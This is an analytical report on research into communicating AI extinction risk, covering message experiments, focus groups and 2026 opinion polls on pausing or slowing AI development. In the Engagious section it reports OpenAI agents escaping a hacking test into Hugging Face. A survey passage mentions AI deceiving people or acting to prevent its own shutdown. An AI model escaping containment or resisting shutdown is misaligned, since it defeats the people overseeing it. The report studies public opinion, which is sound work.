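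Participants first answered questions about their lives. The AI system then wrote the opening of a story about them, and they continued it for six or seven minutes while the system suggested the next few words. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. One comparison group read a story by an expert on the same general topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

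Writing a personal story made the risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's story. Compared with unrelated writing, the gains were 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations.

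| Effect on policy views, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In that experiment, the stories changed the policy views only of people who knew little about the subject. The researchers also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, so the results are not strictly comparable. The expert's story about science funding was hopeful, about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the personal stories described a loss. Some of the difference in closeness may therefore come from the plot. Everyone answered straight after the task, so nobody knows how long the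 effects last.

Many participants found the 14-month wait vivid, but many others found it unbelievable. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they lost sight of the policy question. Scenario writers face the same problem, since a story about losing one's job to an AI system could easily leave a reader worried about work but no better informed about self-improving machines.

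Ashkinaze and colleagues also warn that such a system could make an invented risk feel personal. It asks participants about their jobs and daily lives but not about how likely the event is, so an improbable disaster can feel as personal as a probable one.

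## What tests of messages on the public have found

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that writing personal stories about cuts to science funding made the risk feel much closer to people than unrelated writing did, but hardly changed their views on policy. Similarly, people may understand the argument for an intelligence explosion but reject it, believe it but oppose new laws, or want strict laws but never sign a petition. An advocate who reports that a message "works" may mean that people understood an argument, believed it, supported a policy because of it, or acted on it, so each outcome needs a separate test.

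Researchers seldom test understanding, perhaps because it requires questions with right and wrong answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, asked American adults some questions of this kind. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate. Just under half judged correctly whether it can deceive people, and fewer judged correctly whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. These questions concern present systems, so someone could answer them all correctly without having heard of a self-improvement loop. Hou and colleagues also asked comprehension questions about their alarming "Doomsday" packet, but only to exclude careless readers. Nearly all the other evidence concerns belief, policy and action.

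### Arguments with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, polled the general public more or less out of curiosity. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four polls of about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

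In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and rose by about 1.3 percentage points after participants read an argument. If all 500 people answered, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the poll is weak evidence that reading an argument had any effect.

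The way people gave their answers mattered more. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Button users gave lower estimates even before they had read anything. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers look more acceptable. A difference between two polls about extinction may therefore come from how people entered their answers rather than from what they had heard or read.

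In the first round, unlike the main poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Only 40 people took part in the first round, though chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1% of the time. AI Impacts also compared separate rounds instead of assigning people at random to a version.

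This gives a campaigner who wants people to worry a reason to leave out the strongest objection, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a lay account should include it. A commenter under the post suggests printing a reply after each counterargument, which might cancel the effect and would also teach readers more. AI Impacts has not tried this. A communicator who only wants to inform people need not mind if estimates fall, provided they fall because readers have understood the objection. The poll cannot show whether that happened, because it relied on participants to say whether they had understood.

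One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the three worst at raising estimates. Perhaps they judged it as an argument about music, which would make the high rating reasonable. A high rating does not necessarily mean that a message persuaded people. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

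The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners constantly use, did worst at raising participants' estimates. It told them that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Another commenter suggests that most people had started above 5%, so the experts' figure gave them a reason to lower their estimates. This explanation is plausible, though the exact ranking of arguments is unreliable because only about 45 people read each one. If the explanation is right, citing the well-known 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers can reassure people whom the speaker hopes to alarm.

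Arguments about people losing control of powerful tools, or about events moving too fast, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent agent with its own aims came next. The arguments about more familiar dangers were therefore more effective, which is a little discouraging for anyone explaining superintelligence.

### A bestseller and an evening at Harvard

The most ambitious attempt to change beliefs directly is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose this view, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

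The title reflects a theory of communication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people who worry about AI disagree about how to talk to everyone else. Incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps academics, companies and governments listening. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, polished messages and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case plainly. Both groups believe what they say, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

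The blunt approach did well by the usual standards of publishing. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and its endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. Reviewers either called the book a must-read or dismissed it. But sales are a poor measure of persuasion, because many buyers may already have agreed. MIRI (2026) acknowledges that the book might never have become a bestseller without its supporters' help. It asked them to give similar help to *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, by buying tickets.

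MIRI never expected to make money from the book, which cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. In a fundraising appeal three months after publication, MIRI (2025) wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, but reported as promising signs that journalists now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that friends and strangers took the subject more seriously, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. These impressions come from people in contact with MIRI, who may well be more interested or more polite than average. In the same appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which messages work.

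*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, reports a small measurement made when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who moderated, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments suggested by colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One counterargument was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values.

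About 180 people attended the event. The survey was answered by 129 of them beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
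|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject. The median rose from 50% to 70%, apparently more than the mean, but only because people chose from seven ranges and the middle answer moved into the next one. Among those with a little familiarity, nine people raised their answers, by about one range each.

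Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. They may have been better able to judge the counterarguments, as Kestin and Soares suggest, but so small a group is weak evidence for this. If experts were just as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how an audience would have answered after an hour on some other subject. AI Impacts' poll gives a rough idea of how much people's answers change on their own. A similar share of people changed their estimate in the poll (35%) and at Harvard (39%). In the poll, about as many people raised their estimate as lowered it, whereas at Harvard 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Something about the evening therefore had a real effect. It may have been the argument, but it may also have been a persuasive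 speaker and a sympathetic audience that had just heard which answer he considered right. Soares helped to write the study. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known.

The audience also became more confident in their estimates, especially those slightly familiar with the topic, whose confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But a good speaker could also have raised their confidence without improving their understanding, and the survey did not ask anyone to explain the argument.

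The Harvard audience became more worried even after hearing counterarguments, unlike the participants in AI Impacts' first round. One likely reason is that Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, which is roughly what the commenter had proposed. But the audiences were so different that the comparison proves little. The result is still somewhat encouraging for speakers, because mentioning the best objections did not ruin the talk.

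### An incident in place of a warning

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Unlike Soares's audience, these participants had not given up an evening to hear about AI and extinction, and Engagious was more interested in whether they would support regulation. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part.

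In the July round, people in all four kinds of group supported the six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off AI in a crisis. The script was much less successful at persuading people that catastrophe was plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

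Engagious then replaced the three executives with a recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls this the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

Most of the August participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect on both conservatives and liberals, and says that what had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. This makes sense because the break-in required much less trust than a warning from an executive, who makes money from the product and whom listeners may dislike.

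The evidence for this conclusion is limited, however. Engagious does not name its client or give the size of the groups or any dial scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. An argument that AI makes people dumber had done badly because users did not think this was happening to them, so Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The admission alone may have made some sceptics more receptive. To isolate the effect of the break-in, Engagious would have had to give comparable groups scripts that differed only in that part.

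The incident also supports only some of the script's claims. It shows that AI agents can get past the limits a leading company sets, which is directly relevant to fears about losing control, but not that AI systems improve one another in an accelerating loop or could kill everyone. Even its meaning for control is open to argument. On Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that machines going rogue was the wrong story to tell and a distraction from the real problem.

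Support for regulation also came with conditions that a yes-or-no question would not have revealed. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules but disliked the idea of "more regulation". Some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A script presenting the optimistic case for AI failed with both sides because participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. The script may have been at fault, since Engagious itself describes its arguments as weak.

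### Extinction against jobs and children

It is harder to test whether messages lead people to act, because any action comes after the survey. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages people thought would make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, produced the study with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

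Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating.

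On average, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked lowest or second-lowest with most demographic groups, though it was fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did almost equally well, so the theme seems to have mattered more than the wording. In mental health, by contrast, a single message about a chatbot therapist lowered the theme's average.

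The method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. An extinction message would rank below a jobs message if they persuaded 30% and 40% of people to sign a petition, but also if they persuaded 0.3% and 0.4%. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but the test shows only that it was less effective than five other themes. The test also recorded what people expected they would do, rather than what they did. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs message, which ranked first, may therefore worry people more often than it leads them to act.

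Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak result. People avoid or defend themselves against reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. All three effects appear in research on other subjects, but the researchers concede that they have no direct evidence of them in messages about AI.

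Their own results best fit the last explanation, a lack of personal connection. If people simply avoided thinking about death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but these did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the strong public response to news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A poor grasp of exponential growth might make a forecast hard to believe, but people can react to a short statement about extinction without understanding growth rates. A lack of personal connection explains both why messages about extinction failed and why messages about children succeeded. It also fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on satellite security, in which personal stories changed people's views on policy, though it fits their science-funding experiment less well.

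The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion, is an obvious counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. Their answer is fair, and it suggests that a catastrophe can move people once something like it has happened. The Hugging Face break-in may have made an AI catastrophe feel a little less remote.

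A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also measured whether people acted. Its plan, set out in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to show different people different AI harms, then record both their intentions and real actions such as signing a petition. A forum post by a technology founder, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, summarises the results. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing people were to act afterwards. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

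A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares each harm with the most effective one, so 14 need not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The summary also omits the most useful number, which is how many of those who read about extinction signed the petition. But extinction was the weakest theme in both the trial and the American test, and the trial gave it more than a sentence or two. Jobs were the strongest theme in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain, where the strongest was the environment, which Trippenbach and colleagues had not included.

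The post also misreports Trippenbach and colleagues' third explanation, which was that people lack personal experience of the danger. It credits them instead with the idea that stories need a hero, a victim and someone to rescue. The post then supports its case by comparing about 300 people at a London protest against AI extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the two messages work.

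### Belief without action

Much of the apparent conflict between the Harvard study and the Seismic test disappears when the outcomes they measured are compared. At Harvard, an hour on extinction made people more worried, and Kestin and Soares conclude that such events can meaningfully shift how people see the risk. In Seismic's national survey, extinction did worst of six themes.

| Test | Outcome measured | Participants | Who ran it |
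|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Belief | About 570 Americans | AI Impacts |
| Harvard event | Belief, and whether the risk deserves priority | 89 people who chose to attend | The moderator and the speaker |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script and support for policies | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Engagious, for an unnamed client |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages people expect would make them act | 1,063 Americans | Seismic Foundation, Blue State, Centre for Future Generations |
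| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and a real petition | 3,467 British adults | Social Change Lab |

The audiences were also very different. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares also had an hour to make his case, while the Seismic messages were only a few words long.

Time and a willing audience don't fully explain these results. The Doomsday packet changed the opinions of Americans who had not chosen the subject, after perhaps half an hour of reading. People in the British trial also spent time reading about extinction, yet the extinction message came last for willingness to act. The tests suggest that a full account of the danger can change what people believe, but that this belief leads to action less readily than belief in a danger closer to their daily lives. Jain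 (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes the same gap among American voters: 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

This conclusion is tentative because no single study has measured both outcomes properly. Each group also reached a result that suited its organisation. Kestin and Soares's result suited MIRI, whose main public effort relied on stating the danger bluntly, and Trippenbach and colleagues' result suited the Seismic Foundation, which was looking for themes that would mobilise more people. Both results may still be correct, but it would help if someone with no strategy to defend ran the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend an hour on extinction, jobs or an unrelated topic, and check a month later what they believed and what they had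 done.

### Whether present harms replace the long-term claim

Many campaigners have concluded that they should begin with jobs, children or electricity bills and come to superintelligence later. Engagious recommends this order, starting with current problems and moving to the Hugging Face break-in, future catastrophes and finally regulation. In principle this could inform people about the long-term claim, because listeners who would have dismissed it at the start may consider it once they have some trust in the speaker.

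Engagious' participants supported all six policies whether or not they believed in catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants votes for those policies can stop after the first step. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some online videos backed by AI safety groups leave out the direst forecasts and instead show how fast AI is improving or how existing systems behave unexpectedly. Such videos can be accurate, and those about the pace of improvement cover part of the argument about acceleration. But a viewer could watch several without learning why anyone expects machines to surpass human intelligence.

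Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on tests that measured how much each of more than a thousand political videos increased support for the Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than those on other topics. One example script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, followed by a promise of guaranteed work, healthcare and housing. The script takes its speed and scale from predictions about advanced AI but omits the source, probability and conditions that listeners would need to judge the forecast.

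Trippenbach and colleagues give a different reason for starting with present harms. They argue that public anger about, say, chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could, in their view, later use the same rules against catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds the British case of Molly Russell, a girl whose death led to a debate about harmful content on Instagram and then to a much broader law on online safety.

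These precedents make the argument plausible, but testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is very different from testing whether a model can escape its developers' control or speed up the design of its successor. An inspectorate set up for the first kind of test would have some of the staff and legal powers needed for the second, but might have no mandate to carry it out. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Voters who have heard only about chatbots and children would have little reason to object.

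People can also learn about superintelligence directly, without first hearing about present harms. In a pilot study by Wilson, participants read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Both figures are probably too high, because people who are asked how much their views have changed may try to please the researcher. Even so, three minutes is about the length of many online videos, and it is enough time to cover both a present harm and the long-term argument.

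None of these studies tested whether starting with a present harm helped people understand the long-term claim. Engagious could easily have checked this by asking its participants a week later to explain, in their own words, why AI might become hard to control. If they mentioned only the break-in, that would suggest the script had given them a memorable example without the argument. If they could also explain why later systems might be far more capable, and what might prevent that, then starting with jobs and children would not have kept the technical content from getting across.

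## How public attention grew, and how to read the polls

Message tests measure how a text can affect people who have agreed to read it. Most people instead heard the claims about superintelligence through a few events since 2000, each of which introduced a different audience to a different part of the argument.

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had met Kurzweil in 1998, and the forecasts that excited Kurzweil alarmed him. Such a warning from a leading engineer, in a magazine for people who liked technology, was unusual enough to make news elsewhere. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves and get out of control, and he proposed giving up some research. He explained the danger to readers mainly through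 self-replication and said little about self-improvement.

The Singularity Institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky spoke at the first, at Stanford University, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was sceptical. The audience could hear the definition, the loop and some objections in a single day. But each summit reached only one auditorium of people, most of them already interested in the subject.

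In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn in the *Independent* that too few people were studying the risks of AI. They mentioned that machines might repeatedly improve their own design. Newspapers attributed the warning to Hawking, although Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. That December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race and that it would redesign itself ever faster. Usually, only the first claim appeared in the headlines.

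Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and sold far better than dense academic books usually do. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. People who saw only his post missed the book's long argument and the many conditions attached to it.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short enough for any news bulletin, and people who disagreed about the mechanism, date or probability of extinction could all sign it because it mentioned none of them. Without those details, the audience had no way to judge whether the claim was true.

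It is hard to show that the statement changed many minds. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from about two weeks before the statement, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful effort so far at getting media and public attention. Yet they found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low afterwards, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the stories about chatbots and suicide in August 2025. Searches are a rough measure of concern, since worried people might well have searched for other terms.

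### Wide concern, low priority

The Seismic Foundation's survey of June 2025 covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls. But AI ranked low among the issues people cared about, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

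Trippenbach and colleagues found that women and people with lower incomes were more worried than average, which suggests to them that people see AI as one part of a system that already makes their lives harder. Other pollsters have also found that AI ranks low.

Jain's poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, shows whether those who expected AI to cause extinction also made it a priority. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction likely, including 25% who left AI out of their top two issues and 2% who put it there. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding could change these figures a little, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters made it a priority.

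The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, so someone who named rent and medical bills could still care about others.

AI ranks higher in polls whose questions allow more choices. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. In an American survey reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had risen more than any other issue in a year.

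### The warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Several current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also issued warnings, though some were more worried about a few companies gaining too much power. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed.

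These warnings reached a large audience. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The true share may be somewhat lower, because people like to appear well informed.

More of the argument reached the public than in 2023. Coxon at least hinted at the loop, and Hubinger gave both a probability and a time frame. The Straits Times report left out that Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, so a reader may have thought the 10% referred to the chatbot on their phone. Objections to the loop were mostly missing. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", which showed that he disagreed but didn't explain why.

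### What is inside the 63%

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while the resignation was still in the news. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and the remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

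According to Common Dreams, Politico summed this up as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". Landymore (2026) gave the same figures a much stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The majority depends on the people who chose "moderate risk", the largest of the three groups. Without them the figure is 37%. Nobody knows what probability they had in mind. Someone who agreed with the AI researchers' median of 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, and another person might use "moderate" for 40%.

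None of the three answers measures terror, either. A voter can think the risk is moderate or even high without being frightened by it, as most of Jain's 27% apparently do. Politico's own sentence is closer to the data, but "could" sets too low a threshold. Anyone who sees even a very small risk also thinks that AI could destroy humanity, so on a strict reading the figure should be higher than 63%.

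The top answer is also a problem, because the reports word it differently. The Blaze reported that 17% believe AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reported that 17% are "almost certain" that it *could*. Someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without predicting that it will. A reporter could safely have written that 37% of Americans see at least a significant risk and another 26% a moderate one.

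Other polls confirm that the size of the worried group depends on what level of concern the pollster counts. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found in October that 33% saw a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

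| What respondents had to believe or feel | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | Jain |
| There is a high risk of extinction | 33% | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos |
| There is at least a significant risk | 37% | Politico |
| There is at least a moderate risk | 63% | Politico |
| At least some concern about a possible threat to survival | 73% | Quinnipiac |

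The whole table is consistent with a public that hardly changed its mind, though the 33% and the 73% alone might suggest a large swing in opinion within a few weeks. In the ABC poll, people also judged extinction alongside more familiar dangers, such as hacking (73% saw a high risk) and job losses (65%), which may have made extinction seem less likely than it would have alone.

### Slow, pause and ban

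The same autumn polls produced several different majorities on what to do.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | US adults | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
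| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would a slowdown be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Data for Progress | Published in the second week of September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill with a pause and a ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, and summarizes the result as a wish to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results suggest how this could be consistent with Politico's 48% for a pause. Only 30% chose stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which is in effect a pause, when "slow down" was also an option. Many of the people who told Politico they wanted a pause would probably have settled for a slower pace if offered one.

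The Data for Progress result is stranger. Its poll found 68% support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Common Dreams describes as a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Anyone who supports the whole package should also support the pause, yet the pause alone won 48% in Politico's poll.

Part of the gap comes from undecided people, who made up 22% of Politico's poll but about 7% of the Data for Progress poll. Among people who took a side, 61% supported Politico's pause (48% out of 79%) and 73% supported the bill (68% out of 93%), which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. The samples also differed. In Politico's poll, only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters were undecided, so the people who had voted for neither must have been much less sure. A poll of likely voters leaves most of them out.

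Describing the bill as a pause that would end once the government had rules in place makes it sound limited and sensible, which may explain much of the remaining difference. A permanent ban on something that people regard as dangerous, and that nobody yet sells, also takes nothing away from them today. News of the resignation can hardly explain the difference, since Data for Progress published its figures a day later and had probably finished its interviews before the news broke.

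Two older polls show how much it matters whether people can choose a middle option. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. A Public First poll, included in AI Impacts' review of polls from that year, also let people choose to continue at about the same pace. In that poll, 39% chose the same pace, 33% chose slower and 11% chose faster. Both polls found more support for slowing down than for speeding up, but only the first found a majority for slowing down.

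### Sponsors and preambles

The 72% came from a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. A sponsor with a goal can choose the questions, their order and the reasons attached to each answer, and can decide not to publish results it dislikes.

In a 2024 example reported by TIME, the institute asked voters to choose between two approaches to AI. One was a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The other was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose the careful approach. Describing it as protection from terrorists probably made voters more likely to choose it.

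But the wording may have mattered less than it seems. In December 2025, pollsters working for Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Neither sponsor campaigns for slower AI, yet both got about the same answer as the institute. All three polls offered a choice between two extremes, with no option for people who want both safety and speed.

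*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, has a more leading question. Between 6 and 11 September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether they believed that "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous". The question then listed biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users, as examples. Of those asked, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

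The question is only about what "could" happen, so almost anyone with an opinion would agree, and someone who worries only about blackmail has to give the same answer as someone who worries about a nuclear bomb. The next question in the published results is whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. Respondents had just been thinking about nuclear weapons when they reached it. A neutral poll would have put the regulation question first or randomized the order.

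In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked Americans about each AI policy separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Together these shares far exceed 100%, so many people must have supported both. A campaigner can quote either figure truthfully, but neither shows which policy people would choose if they had to pick one.

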